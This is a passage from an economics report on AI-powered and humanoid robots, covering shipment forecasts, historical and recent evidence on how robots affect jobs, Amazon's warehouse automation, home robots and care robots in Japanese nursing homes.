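Even IDC's higher forecast falls short of that fleet. If shipments grow by the same percentage each year, from 18,500 in 2025 to 750,000 in 2030, makers will have shipped about 1.4 million humanoids worldwide for all uses by then. If the share doing real-world work stays at today's 30 percent, about 420,000 of them would be doing such work. Omdia's forecast fits the late 2030s better. At 2.6 million a year, the industry would ship 3 million robots in 14 months and 10 million in under four years, though only some would go to America.

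American supply may lag behind. IDC doesn't expect US makers to reach mass production until the end of 2028, according to its *What Does the US Robotics Ban on Foreign Imports Really Mean?* (2026). In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission introduced an import rule that blocks new foreign models but exempts fixed industrial arms and lets already approved models stay on sale. IDC estimates that if the rule lasts, the American market will have 58 percent fewer humanoids in 2030 than it would have had otherwise.

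Most of these forecasters benefit when the market grows. IDC, Counterpoint, SAG and Omdia sell market data, which more people buy when an industry is booming. Morgan Stanley earns fees when companies raise money. Agility published its projections while asking shareholders to approve its merger, and Musk's 2025 pay package includes a goal of one million robots. Gartner also sells research, but mostly to companies deciding what to buy, which would resent advice that led them into a failed project.

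Customers that own shares in a robot maker also have a reason to try its robots even if the robots don't yet save money. Robotics 24/7's *Agility Robotics goes public, merges with Churchill Capital Corp XI* shows that Amazon and Schaeffler have both invested in Agility and use its robot, Digit.

A financial interest doesn't make a forecast wrong, and some recent forecasts of shipments have been too low. The research firm TrendForce expected Chinese output to grow by 94 percent in 2026, according to I-Connect007's *China’s Humanoid Robot Output to Up 94% in 2026*. World shipments, nearly all of them Chinese, roughly quadrupled in the first half of the year. Morgan Stanley has repeatedly raised its forecasts. Most of the promises that failed were about getting robots to do useful work, which is much harder than building them.

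Investors are betting that the work will follow. One widely quoted total puts robotics investment in 2025 at $40.7 billion, almost two and a half times the value of a year's industrial robot installations. Such totals vary greatly depending on whether they include driverless vehicles and drones, so they are a poor guide to investment in humanoids. Individual deals are a clearer guide. Unitree raised about $905 million when it went public in August 2026, more than the roughly $740 million that IDC estimates all humanoid makers earned in the first half of the year. Agility's merger valued it at about 1,400 times its annual revenue. Rojas (2026), in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*, reports that the company's shares opened at $11.26, above the $10 price in the deal.

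### Why robots that move goods sold first

The International Federation of Robotics counted about 117,000 transport and logistics robots among 2025 sales, roughly 40 times the number of humanoids that went into real-world work that year. Many of these logistics robots run fairly simple navigation software, so not all of them count as AI-powered, but businesses are clearly buying them to do a job.

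Carrying goods was easier to automate partly because engineers could standardise the load. A warehouse can put thousands of different products on identical shelves or carts, so a robot can carry a shelf without having to identify what is on it. Small errors also matter less when a robot only has to move around.

The savings are also large and easy to see. Suppose a worker picks 60 items an hour and spends half the time walking between shelves. If robots bring the shelves to the worker, output could rise to 120 items an hour, with the worker still doing the difficult part, handling the items. Amazon built its large robot fleet mainly on this principle.

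A humanoid that handles goods has to compete with the process as it runs after this improvement. In the example, the worker no longer walks, so the robot must match a person who picks 120 items an hour at a fixed station, where legs don't help. Humanoids have a better chance at the short, repetitive transfers that people still do between machines, such as moving totes from a mobile robot to a conveyor.

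### The robot boom of the early 1980s

Forecasters made a similar mistake about useful robots forty years ago. H. Allan Hunt and Timothy Hunt of the W.E. Upjohn Institute, an American centre for employment research, wrote *Human Resource Implications of Robotics* (1983) to correct exaggerated predictions. The United States then had roughly 7,000 robots, and they expected 50,000 to 100,000 by 1990. The actual number was roughly 40,000. Growth of about 24 percent a year is fast for any industrial machine, but it fell short of a forecast meant to be cautious.

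General Motors was the most important buyer. It planned to have 14,000 robots by 1990, set up a joint robot company with the Japanese maker Fanuc in 1982, and spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and equipment. The results were often poor. The press reported that robots at its showcase plant in Detroit sprayed paint on each other instead of the cars. When General Motors cut back in the second half of the decade, American robot orders fell sharply and several makers left the business.

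Part of the problem was that a line of robots stops more often than any single robot in it. If 100 robots work in a row, each is available 99.5 percent of the time and any fault stops them all, the line runs only 61 percent of the time (0.995 to the power of 100).

General Motors got better results from reorganising work. It ran a plant in Fremont, where Tesla now builds Optimus, jointly with Toyota, using Toyota's methods and much less new automation. Womack, Jones and Roos found in *The Machine That Changed the World* (1990) that Fremont needed about 19 hours of labour to assemble a car, compared with 31 at a conventional General Motors plant in Massachusetts.

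Today's robots have some advantages over those of the 1980s. Learned control lets them handle parts that are slightly out of place, which the earlier machines often could not do. Customers can rent a robot and return it, so a mistake costs them less. Most pilots also put a few robots at separate stations, where a fault need not stop everything else. This last advantage will shrink if factories start to link large numbers of robots.

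The dependence on a few buyers looks more like earlier automation. General Motors part-owned its main robot supplier, much as Tesla will be the first customer for its own robots. SAG estimates that Chinese customers account for more than 85 percent of world demand for humanoids. Some of that demand comes from government centres that collect training data. If those centres stopped buying, shipments could fall steeply even while more robots went to work in factories.

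## What happens to the workers

American areas more exposed to industrial robots lost jobs between 1990 and 2007. In Germany, robots eliminated factory jobs but left total employment unchanged, and in Japan, falling robot prices seem to have raised employment. AI-powered robots still do very little paid work, so the evidence on earlier machines is the best guide to whether displaced workers will find other productive work, one of the six conditions for a national productivity gain.

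### How the same robot can create or destroy jobs

Economists often model a job as a set of tasks. A welder also moves parts, climbs ladders and inspects seams, and a robot may take over only the welding. The firm then needs fewer people for each product, which lowers its demand for workers (the displacement effect), but it sells more products, which raises that demand (the productivity effect).

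A third effect comes from new tasks, such as maintaining the robots or making goods that used to be too expensive. Autor, Chin, Salomons and Seegmiller estimate in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 worked in kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. But new tasks take time to appear, and they may require different skills or arise in other towns.

Suppose 1,000 people make a product that costs $10 a unit, all of it labour, split evenly across ten tasks. Robots take over three of the tasks and halve their cost. Each unit now costs $8.50 and needs 30 percent less labour. If the makers pass on the whole saving, employment depends on how strongly buyers respond to the lower price.

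| Market | Extra sales for each 1% fall in price | Total rise in sales | Workers afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread for local shops | 0.5% | 8% | 759 |
| Furniture for export | 3% | 63% | 1,140 |

Sales have to rise by 43 percent to keep all 1,000 people employed. Bread sales rise by much less, because people eat only so much bread. The furniture maker, however, can take customers from rivals all over the world.

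The size of the cost saving matters as much as how buyers respond. If the robots cut the cost of the three tasks by only 10 percent, the price falls to $9.70 and even the furniture maker ends up with 767 workers. This is the "so-so" automation described earlier.

For small changes in this example, employment holds steady if each 1 percent fall in price raises sales by about 1 percent divided by the fraction of a task's cost that robots save. Sales must therefore rise by 2 percent when robots save half the cost, 3.3 percent when they save 30 percent, and 10 percent when they save 10 percent. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) derive a fuller version of this condition that also allows for other equipment. If a third of production costs go to such equipment, a 30 percent saving means sales must rise by 4.5 percent for each 1 percent fall in price. They think few industries would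 meet this condition, so they expect robots to reduce employment in the industries that adopt them, relative to other industries.

Some of the furniture maker's new jobs replace jobs at its competitors. This can raise employment in a town or a country, but not in the world as a whole.

### American commuting zones, 1990 to 2007

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested the model on 722 commuting zones, which are areas where most people both live and work. Nobody had counted the robots in each zone, so they estimated its exposure from the industries it had:

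exposure = sum over industries of (share of the zone's workers in the industry × robots added per 1,000 workers in the industry)

Suppose carmakers add 40 robots per 1,000 workers and other industries add none. A town with 10 percent of its workers in car plants has an exposure of 4 robots per 1,000 workers, and a town with 1 percent has an exposure of 0.4.

Like Graetz and Michaels, Acemoglu and Restrepo needed a measure of adoption that local booms and slumps could not distort. They used the number of robots the same industries had added in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were all ahead of the United States in robotics. They also subtracted the robots an industry would have added just by growing, and took each zone's mix of industries from 1970, before robots were common.

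Between 1993 and 2007, the United States added about one robot per 1,000 workers. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that an increase of that size lowered a commuting zone's employment rate by 0.39 percentage points and its wages by 0.77 percent, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots. After allowing for benefits that spread to other zones, they estimate that it lowered the national employment rate by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent.

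Brown reports in *A new study measures the actual impact of robots on jobs* that the losses were largest among machinists, assemblers, material handlers and welders. People without a college degree lost far more than graduates, but even workers with advanced degrees did not gain. Construction, shops and personal services also lost jobs, although they use hardly any robots.

The main weakness of this method is that something other than robots may have hurt the same industries in both the United States and Europe. The results held when Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for several other possible causes, including imports from China and Mexico, and when they left out the car industry, which had 38 percent of the robots. The most exposed zones had not done worse than others between 1970 and 1990, and other kinds of capital, including computers, did not have the same negative effect. These checks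 make the result fairly convincing for the period, though they can't exclude a cause that nobody measured. The robot data are also imperfect, since about 30 percent of the robots had no recorded industry and had to be assigned to industries in the same proportions as the rest.

### Six jobs per robot locally, 3.3 nationally

The number of jobs lost per robot follows from the employment rates. About 61 percent of the relevant population had jobs, so every 1,000 workers came from a population of about 1,650. One extra robot lowered local employment by 0.39 percent of 1,650, or about six people. *How many jobs do robots really replace?* (Dizikes, 2020) gives a slightly higher figure, 6.6. The national effect of 0.2 percent works out to 3.3 jobs per robot.

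Most robots could not directly replace six people. A robot that works two shifts at human speed does the work of two. Much of the remaining local job loss probably occurs because people who lose factory jobs buy less from local shops and builders, which then need fewer staff.

The national figure is smaller because it includes benefits that all zones share, such as cheaper cars and higher profits for shareholders. A comparison between zones cannot measure these benefits, so Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated them with a model of trade between zones. The figure of 3.3 therefore rests on more assumptions than the local one. The 2017 version of *Robots and Jobs* gave a national range of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, or roughly 3 to 5.6 jobs per robot.

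Brown puts the total loss by 2020 at about 400,000 jobs. That is less than 0.3 percent of American employment, but the losses were concentrated in places such as Detroit, the most exposed zone.

Multiplying the estimate of 3.3 jobs lost per robot by a much larger number of robots would be a mistake. For the 9.6 million robots in the earlier calculation, the result would be 32 million lost jobs, which is a fifth of US employment and far more than the 19 million people whose tasks those robots would take over. The estimate comes from an increase of one robot per 1,000 workers, whereas 9.6 million robots would add almost 60 per 1,000. Each robot might also save more money, or less, than a welding arm did in 2000, which would change the productivity effect.

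Forecasts based on the study have already gone wrong because fewer robots were installed than they assumed. In one scenario that Brown describes, the United States would add 5.25 robots per 1,000 workers between 2015 and 2025, lowering the employment rate by 1 percentage point. Ten years of installations at the 2025 rate would add only 2.4 per 1,000 workers, even if none wore out.

### Germany, Japan and Finland

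Germany has far more robots per worker than the United States, but its service firms, especially those that sell to other businesses, added enough jobs to make up for the manufacturing jobs lost to robots. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found this by applying much the same method to German counties from 1994 to 2014, using social security records that follow each worker from job to job. Robots reduced manufacturing employment by about half as much as in the United States. *German Robots*, an earlier version of the study, estimated that each robot eliminated two manufacturing jobs.

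In the German records, factory workers in exposed industries became more likely to stay with their employer, usually by moving to a different and better-paid job in the same plant. Those who had to leave their plant lost a lot of income and did not easily recover it. Most of the fall in factory jobs came from plants hiring fewer young people. Many of them started in services instead, and more went to university rather than into vocational training. Dauth and colleagues think young people may even have benefited in the long run.

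*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that robots raised employment in Japan between 1978 and 2017. The study uses robot prices, which fell at different rates for different tasks. When welding robots became cheaper than assembly robots, carmakers gained more than electronics firms because they do more welding. When the price of the robots an industry used fell by 1 percent, the industry bought about 1.5 percent more of them and employed 0.44 percent more people. Across commuting zones, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised employment by 2.2 percent.

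That last figure equals 22 extra jobs per robot, which is too many to come from operating and maintaining the machines. Cheaper robots may have helped Japanese exporters expand, creating more jobs at suppliers and in local services. The estimate may also include the effects of other improvements in the same industries.

*New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2022) examines Finnish manufacturers that applied for government subsidies to buy advanced machinery, including robots and computer-controlled machine tools. It reports that firms that received the money increased employment by about 23 percent compared with similar firms that did not. The mix of skills hardly changed. Most firms used the machines to make new products or to expand, and few used them to make the same things with fewer people.

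The Finnish result doesn't show what happened at the firms' competitors. In Spain, firms that adopted robots grew while their competitors shrank. Brown reports the same in France, where manufacturers that added robots became more productive and profitable but employment in their industries fell.

Other European studies are closer to the German result than to the American one. Dottori (2020), in *Robots and Employment*, used a similar method for Italy up to 2016 and found no harmful effect. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022) found that robots raised employment, mainly because fewer people lost or left their jobs, and particularly in countries with low or average labour costs.

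### Why the results differ

Exports may explain part of the difference. Germany and Japan sell a large share of their cars and machinery abroad, so they resemble the furniture maker more than the bakery. The stronger effect in Europe's cheaper countries fits this, because robots may have helped their factories win orders that would otherwise have gone to more expensive countries. But most of the jobs that offset Germany's losses were in services, so exports can explain them only if growing manufacturers bought more from nearby service firms.

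The evidence for job protection is more direct. Dauth and colleagues found that losses of factory jobs were concentrated in German regions with weaker unions. An employer that can't easily dismiss a welder has a reason to retrain them. But this protection mostly helps people who already have jobs, which may be why the adjustment fell on young Germans.

Ageing affects both how many robots a country uses and how those robots affect employment. Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute much of the difference in robot use between countries to a shortage of middle-aged production workers, which is more severe in Germany, Japan and South Korea than in the United States. A plant whose welders are retiring can install robots without dismissing anyone.

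The Finnish and American studies cover different types of machine. A machine tool that lets a firm make a new part doesn't displace workers who make its existing products. Acemoglu and Restrepo also found no job losses from equipment other than robots, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

The Japanese and American results may differ mainly because the researchers measured different things. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, employment can fall when robots become able to do a new task, because they replace the people who did it. If robots that already do a task become cheaper or faster, nobody else is displaced and employment rises. The American study is designed to measure the effect of robots taking on new tasks, while the Japanese study uses falling robot prices. Both results could be right even for the same factory, if employment falls when robots replace its welders and rises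 later when cheaper robots help it sell more cars.

Learned control extends the range of tasks that robots can do, so the early effect of AI-powered robots should be closer to the American result. Lower robot prices will also displace people at first, because many robots can already do tasks for which they are too expensive. Firms start to switch when a robot becomes slightly cheaper than a worker. The result is so-so automation, which displaces workers but saves firms little. Further price cuts increase the saving without displacing more people from those tasks. Workers may therefore fare worst in the years when robots first become competitive.

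### Telephone operators

The dial telephone eliminated almost an entire occupation, whereas industrial robots usually took over part of a factory's work. Until the 1920s, operators connected most American calls by plugging cables into a switchboard, and this was one of the most common jobs for young women. AT&T, the dominant telephone company, installed mechanical switching in more than half of the network between 1920 and 1940. Because it converted one city at a time, researchers can compare cities before and after the change.

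*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) uses census records to study what happened to telephone operators when cities switched to dialling. After a city switched, the number of young operators fell by more than half, and about 2 percent of all jobs for young women disappeared almost at once. But women who reached working age after the switch were as likely to have a job as those in cities that still used operators. Some became secretaries or typists, and others took lower-paid service jobs, such as restaurant work.

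Women who were already operators when the machines arrived did worse. Ten years later, they were less likely to be working than operators in other cities, and those with jobs were more likely to be in lower-paid occupations. Total employment recovered mainly because new entrants chose different jobs, which did little to help experienced operators.

In Germany, by contrast, robots mostly affected young people, while established workers kept their jobs. One likely reason is that a car plant has many other tasks for a displaced welder, whereas a dial exchange had few for an operator. If so, AI-powered robots would threaten people whose job is mainly one task, such as driving a truck, more than those who do a mixture of tasks at a large site.

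The switch to automatic exchanges was also slow nationally. The Bell System, AT&T's network, did not replace its last manual exchange until 1978, almost 60 years after it began replacing them. Although the change was sudden in each city, new generations had time to avoid the occupation.

### Which jobs are exposed

Two studies from 2026 ranked American occupations by their exposure to robots. Both score the content of jobs, but they measure different things.

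Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, looked at what robots might do if physical AI delivers on its promise. They took 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and moving over rough ground, and 52 human abilities from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. A language model rated how closely each capability relates to each ability, from 0 to 4. An occupation's exposure is the average of these ratings, with more weight on the abilities that the job needs most:

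exposure = Σ (relatedness of ability × importance × level) ÷ Σ (importance × level)

Of 774 occupations, pile-driver operators were the most exposed to AI-powered robots, followed by sewing machine operators, hand sewers, logging equipment operators and people who press clothes. Truck drivers came seventh. Most of the 20 least exposed occupations were university teaching jobs. Broad job families that are more exposed to robots tend to be less exposed to AI software, with a correlation of −0.93. Exposure to robots is also concentrated in lower-paid work. Eighteen percent of workers are in industries highly exposed to robots, compared with 43 percent for AI software.

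Some of the rankings show why this kind of exposure is a poor guide to which jobs robots will replace soon. Hand sewers rank third, although soft cloth is among the hardest things for a robot to handle. Airline pilots rank 14th, partly because the method gives a high score to spatial orientation, which almost every mobile robot needs. The language model was instructed to ignore cost, reliability and regulation, and not to estimate whether robots would replace workers. Sartor and colleagues describe the result as an upper bound and as a ranking, not an absolute level.

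Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (Legate-Yang and Massenkoff, 2026) starts from what robots have already shown they can do. It covers about 19,000 tasks in some 900 occupations (최, 2026, *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*). Physical tasks take up 46 percent of American working time, and robots can do 74 percent of that work, or 34 percent of all working time. Driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, while nursing and general repair are not.

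This figure is much higher than Rivière and Denain's assessment of robot skills might suggest, because it includes tasks that robots can do only in favourable conditions. The study distinguishes between places built for robots, such as assembly lines, fairly orderly places, such as warehouses, and unpredictable places, such as roads. A task that a robot can do on an assembly line counts towards the 74 percent even if the robot would fail at it in an ordinary workshop.

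Almost all of the exposure disappears once cost is included, because robots are cheaper than people for only 0.3 percent of job tasks. Packing is one of the few occupations where robots can compete on cost, since they can do 97 percent of the work. A robot can weld, but automating the rest of a welder's job, such as moving large parts and climbing ladders, would cost about five times as much as the worker.

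Legate-Yang and Massenkoff calculate that the competitive share would take 40 years to reach 10 percent if robot prices keep falling by about 3 percent a year, or about 70 percent in total. It would take only about 11 years if prices fell by about 10 percent a year, as quality-adjusted robot prices did between 1990 and 2005. It could also take longer, because engineers' time and supervision may not get cheaper as fast as the machines do.

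Anthropic's study also reports that wages and employment fell more over the past 50 years in jobs more exposed to robots. Exposure is therefore a somewhat useful guide to long-term trends. But many of these jobs also faced foreign competition and other kinds of automation, so robots may have caused only part of the decline.

### Amazon's robots and its hiring

Amazon is the best case for studying robots and jobs at a single employer, because it has more than a million robots and about 1.5 million employees. It bought Kiva, the maker of its first warehouse robots, in 2012. The table uses rounded figures from Amazon's announcements and financial reports.

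| Date | Robots | Employees |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| End of 2021 | 350,000 | 1,610,000 |
| End of 2023 | 750,000 | 1,530,000 |
| Mid-2025 | 1,000,000 | 1,550,000 |

Until 2021, Amazon added both robots and workers, much like the furniture maker in the example. Lower costs and faster delivery helped it win customers, and the pandemic brought many more. Since 2021, the number of robots has almost tripled while employment has fallen slightly, even though sales rose by more than a third between 2021 and 2024. Some of the sales growth came from inflation and from cloud computing, which needs few warehouse workers.

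Amazon's employee totals are a rough measure of what happened in its warehouses, because they include office staff and exclude the many delivery drivers who work for contractors. The 16,000 job cuts Amazon announced in January 2026, and the 14,000 it announced the previous October, were in its offices.

Weise (2025) described Amazon's plans for its warehouses, based on internal documents, in a New York Times article, *Amazon Plans to Replace More Than Half a Million Jobs With Robots*. Amazon's automation team expected that by 2027 the company could avoid hiring more than 160,000 people in the United States, which would save about 30 cents on each item. Executives told the board that they hoped to keep the American workforce flat until 2033 while selling twice as many products. That would eliminate the need for more than 600,000 additional hires.

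Amazon's model for this plan is a warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, with about 1,000 robots. The warehouse needed a quarter fewer workers than it would have without automation, and Amazon expected that figure to rise to about half. The company planned to copy the design at around 40 sites by the end of 2027. An older warehouse near Atlanta with 4,000 workers might need up to 1,200 fewer after conversion, a reduction Amazon hoped to make through normal turnover.

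Amazon replied that the documents were incomplete, reflected one team's view and did not represent its overall hiring strategy. It also pointed to its plan to hire 250,000 people for the holiday season. Seasonal hiring is weak evidence about permanent staffing, but the rest of the reply is reasonable, because an automation team has an incentive to promise large savings. The figures are best read as a target that Amazon may miss.

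Even if Amazon fully met the target, the national effect would be modest. The 600,000 workers it would avoid hiring equal about 0.4 percent of American employment. If they all worked elsewhere at average productivity, output would be 0.4 percent higher by 2033, or about 0.05 percentage points a year. That is half the threshold, before subtracting the cost of the robots.

Avoided hiring is also hard to see in labour statistics, because nobody loses a job. It affects people who look for warehouse work in 2030 and find fewer openings, like the young Germans who could not start in a factory. How much it affects them depends on what other jobs are available nearby, and in many towns an Amazon warehouse is among the largest employers.

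### Labour shortages and ageing

Robots do the least harm to workers where employers can't find enough people. Suppose four of a plant's 100 workers retire each year and it can replace only two. Without robots, its workforce shrinks each year and its output probably falls. If robots do the work of the missing two, the plant can maintain its output without displacing anyone.

Japan is the clearest case of a labour shortage driving demand for robots. Its population aged 15 to 64 has fallen from about 87 million in the mid-1990s to about 74 million, and many employers, including care homes, look to robots to fill vacancies. Robots can also add more to national output in an ageing country, because without them the work often wouldn't get done.

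Employers' complaints about labor shortages are not always good evidence that workers are scarce. A warehouse may have vacancies because it pays too little for hard work, and a higher wage would fill them. If it buys robots instead, no current employee loses a job, but workers miss out on the raise. The evidence for a shortage is stronger when jobs stay empty even though pay is rising faster than elsewhere.

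Retirement could absorb the displacement from a small fleet of robots but probably not from a large one. About 44 million Americans work in seven mostly manual job families in Sartor and colleagues' data, including transport, production, construction and food service. If people stay in such work for 40 years, about 1.1 million retire each year.

The smaller fleet in the earlier calculation, about 3 million robots, would take over the work of about 600,000 people a year for ten years. Employers could in principle manage that by not replacing everyone who retires. The larger fleet of about 10 million would take over the work of 1.9 million people a year, so around 800,000 more would have to move into other kinds of work each year. Retirements also won't always happen in the towns and occupations where the robots arrive. If firms automate mainly by leaving vacancies unfilled, young people without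 degrees will have to find a different way into work.

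## New markets: homes, care, construction and driverless vehicles

Robots can also do unpaid work or provide services that people could not buy before. These uses affect national statistics quite differently from the automation of existing paid work. A robot that moves bins in a warehouse and one that does a family's laundry might save the same number of hours, but only the warehouse robot would clearly raise measured productivity.

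### Paid work, new products and unpaid work

| What the robot does | GDP | Benefit to consumers | Labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaces paid work, such as moving bins | Rises if the displaced workers produce something else | Lower prices, if firms pass on the saving | Rises |
| Sells something new, such as night-time rides in a town without taxis | Includes the new sales, but customers buy less of other things | What customers would have been willing to pay, minus the price | Rises only if the new business produces more per hour than the average |
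| Replaces unpaid work, such as a family's laundry | Includes the robot in the year of purchase, then almost nothing | The value of the time saved, minus the cost of the robot | Hardly changes |

New products are hard to measure because statisticians adjust spending for inflation by comparing this year's prices with last year's, and a new product has no earlier price. Americans could buy mobile phone service from 1983, but the consumer price index left it out until 1998, as the economist Jerry Hausman pointed out. Official figures therefore missed most of the early gains.

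### A $20,000 robot that saves seven hours a week

Suppose a household buys a $20,000 robot that lasts five years and saves seven hours of housework a week, or 1,820 hours in total.

Consumer spending includes the $20,000 in the year of purchase. If a foreign factory made the robot, statisticians subtract the import, which leaves only the American seller's margin in GDP. Over the next four years, the robot adds a little electricity and perhaps some repairs to GDP. Statisticians include an estimated rent for owner-occupied homes, but they don't count the work that household appliances do.

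The value of the time depends on what an hour is worth to the family.

| Value of an hour | Per year | Over five years | After paying for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 (the family doesn't mind the chores much) | $3,640 | $18,200 | −$1,800 |
| $17 (roughly a cleaner's wage) | $6,188 | $30,940 | $10,940 |
| $37 (roughly the average American wage) | $13,468 | $67,340 | $47,340 |

The robot pays for itself if the family values its time at more than $11 an hour. At $17, the family gains almost $11,000, none of which appears in GDP.

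If a family member uses the seven hours to do paid work at $37 an hour, GDP rises by about $13,500 a year. But hours worked also rise, so output per hour stays about the same.

In a home that used to pay a cleaner, the same robot replaces paid work. Seven hours a week at $25 an hour comes to $9,100 a year, and GDP falls by that amount until the family spends the money on something else and the cleaner finds other work.

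The US Bureau of Economic Analysis publishes a separate account that includes housework, but it wouldn't measure the gain correctly either. It values housework mainly by multiplying the hours people spend on it by a domestic worker's wage. If a robot saved seven hours of housework a week, the account would show a loss of about $6,200 a year, partly offset by the estimated value of the robot's services, even if the home was just as clean.

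The missing amount could be large nationwide. If all of America's roughly 130 million households had such a robot, the time saved would be worth about $800 billion a year at $17 an hour. The robots would cost $520 billion a year, leaving $280 billion, close to the $300 billion needed to pass the productivity threshold. So home robots could make Americans better off by about as much as 10 million working robots would, without ever passing the threshold.

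### Did washing machines reduce housework?

The example assumes that a robot that can do seven hours of housework saves the family seven hours, but earlier appliances often saved less time than their owners expected.

Household appliances made individual chores faster. *Engines of Liberation* (Greenwood, Seshadri and Yorukoglu, 2005) cites a test from the 1940s in which washing 38 pounds of laundry took four hours by hand and 41 minutes with an electric machine. In the paper's economic model, household technology accounts for more than half of the rise in married women's employment between 1900 and 1980.

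Records of how people spent their time are less favourable. Joann Vanek found in 1974 that American women without paid jobs did about 52 hours of housework a week in the 1920s and 55 hours in the 1960s, although most homes had acquired electric appliances in between. Valerie Ramey combined many early surveys in *Time Spent in Home Production in the Twentieth-Century United States* (2009) and found that women of working age did about six fewer hours of housework a week in 1965 than in 1900, and another 12 fewer by 2005. Men did 13 more hours a week in 2005 than in 1900, so the average for the whole population hardly changed.

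The historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan gave two reasons in *More Work for Mother* (1983). Families washed their clothes more often once washing became easier, and they did work themselves that servants and commercial laundries used to do. The second change moved work out of GDP, the opposite of what happens when a family hires a cleaner.

Both sides could be partly right. Appliances reduced the time needed to run a home, but many women took the benefit as cleaner clothes until better jobs gave them a reason to do less housework. The largest fall in women's housework hours came after 1965, when most homes already had a washing machine. A family with a robot might likewise take part of the benefit as a tidier house and save only four hours a week, which would free less time for paid work.

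### What home robots cost now

The household robots that sell in large numbers each do one job. iRobot launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002 for about $200. Basic robot vacuums still cost roughly that much, while models that mop and empty themselves can cost over $1,000. Robot lawnmowers range from several hundred dollars to several thousand. A $300 vacuum that saves an hour a week for five years costs $1.15 per hour saved, about a tenth of the hourly cost of the $20,000 robot in the example.

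The best-known home humanoid is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. It costs $20,000, or $499 a month, with a $200 deposit, and 1X planned to deliver the first ones to American homes at the end of 2026, according to Mielnik (2026) in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*. Its hands have touch sensors and can change a light bulb or pick grapes. But 钟 (2026) notes in *1X NEO机器人手部大升级* that engineers pre-programmed or remotely controlled some of the movements in the demonstration video. Vargas (2026) concludes in *Home robots can already walk* that the hardware still needs reliable autonomy before it can handle everyday chores.

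For now, people do much of the work. 1X plans to let its AI handle some tasks while remote operators do the rest, and to use data from customers' homes to improve the model. In October 2026 the Russian technology magazine Computerra reported that an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls NEO. Remote operation also lets a stranger see inside the home, which Mielnik notes has raised privacy concerns.

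A remotely operated robot doesn't save labour overall. If it works at half the speed of a person, replacing seven hours of housework a week would take 14 hours of an operator's time, or about 61 hours a month. At $8 an hour, the operator would cost $485, nearly all of the $499 fee. The family would have more free time only because someone else was doing its housework remotely. If the operator lived in the same country, GDP would rise as unpaid work became paid work. Labour productivity would probably fall, because the new job would produce much less per hour than the average job.

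Remote operation could still be worthwhile for 1X if the data it produces soon allow the robots to work alone. The best measure of progress toward that is operator hours per robot.

### Robots in Japanese nursing homes

Care is a more promising market than housework in one respect, because somebody already pays for it and employers can't find enough staff. Japan expects to be short of 570,000 care workers by 2040. The job is physically hard, and in 2017 it paid an average of 965 yen an hour, only 63 yen above the average minimum wage.

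Some of the best evidence on robots in services comes from Japanese nursing homes. In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector*, Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues (2026) studied 857 homes in 2017, of which 26 percent used some kind of robot. Most of the robots were much simpler than a humanoid. About 15 percent of the homes had monitoring systems, which tell staff when a resident has fallen or left their bed. About 8 percent had machines, some of them wearable, that help staff lift people, and 5 percent had robots that help residents move, wash or use the toilet.

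Well-managed homes may be more likely both to buy robots and to keep their staff. Eggleston and colleagues therefore instrumented for robot adoption with the number of robots each prefecture planned to subsidise per nursing home. The subsidies typically covered half of a robot's price, up to about $1,000. Prefectures with and without subsidies had similar labour markets beforehand, which makes it more plausible that the subsidies affected staffing only through robots.

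With this method, homes that adopted robots had about 26 percent more staff, including 28 percent more care workers and 39 percent more nurses. All of the increase was in non-regular staff, who have temporary or part-time contracts and fewer benefits. Managers at these homes were also less likely to report trouble keeping staff.

The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. An average home has 80 staff, so 26 percent means 21 more people, which is a large increase for a few cheap machines to cause. A simple comparison without the instrument showed only 3 to 8 percent more staff. The survey also counted people, not hours, so a home that replaced 10 full-time workers with 20 half-time workers would appear to have added staff.

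Revenue did not grow faster at care homes with robots. The government sets prices, and long-stay homes are about 97 percent full, so they have little room to increase revenue. If staff numbers rise while revenue stays the same, measured output per worker falls, even if residents get better care.

Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston (2024), in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, examined quality directly by surveying homes in 2020 and 2022. Staff at homes that adopted robots spent more of their effort on tasks that need human contact, and the homes used fewer physical restraints. The think tank ITIF (2024) gives the main figures from the surveys. Pressure ulcers, which develop when people lie too long in one position, fell by 26 percent, and falls at night decreased by 7 percent. Productivity and revenue rose by 2 percent. Total employment also increased, but the number of full-time care workers fell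 by 3 percent.

Robots that help residents move around, however, were associated with more falls, according to a brief the researchers wrote for the Cato Institute. The study shows only associations, and homes that were already improving may have bought more robots. Still, a monitoring system could plausibly prevent ulcers and falls by alerting staff to residents who need help. In the 2026 paper's separate survey of more than 700 managers, 72 percent agreed that such systems relieve mental stress.

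A 26 percent fall in pressure ulcers would matter a great deal to nursing home residents but hardly affect GDP. The nursing home would charge the same regulated daily fee, and less would be spent on treatment. A robot that let someone stay at home instead of moving into a nursing home would reduce GDP by the whole fee until the money and staff went to other uses.

### Driverless taxis

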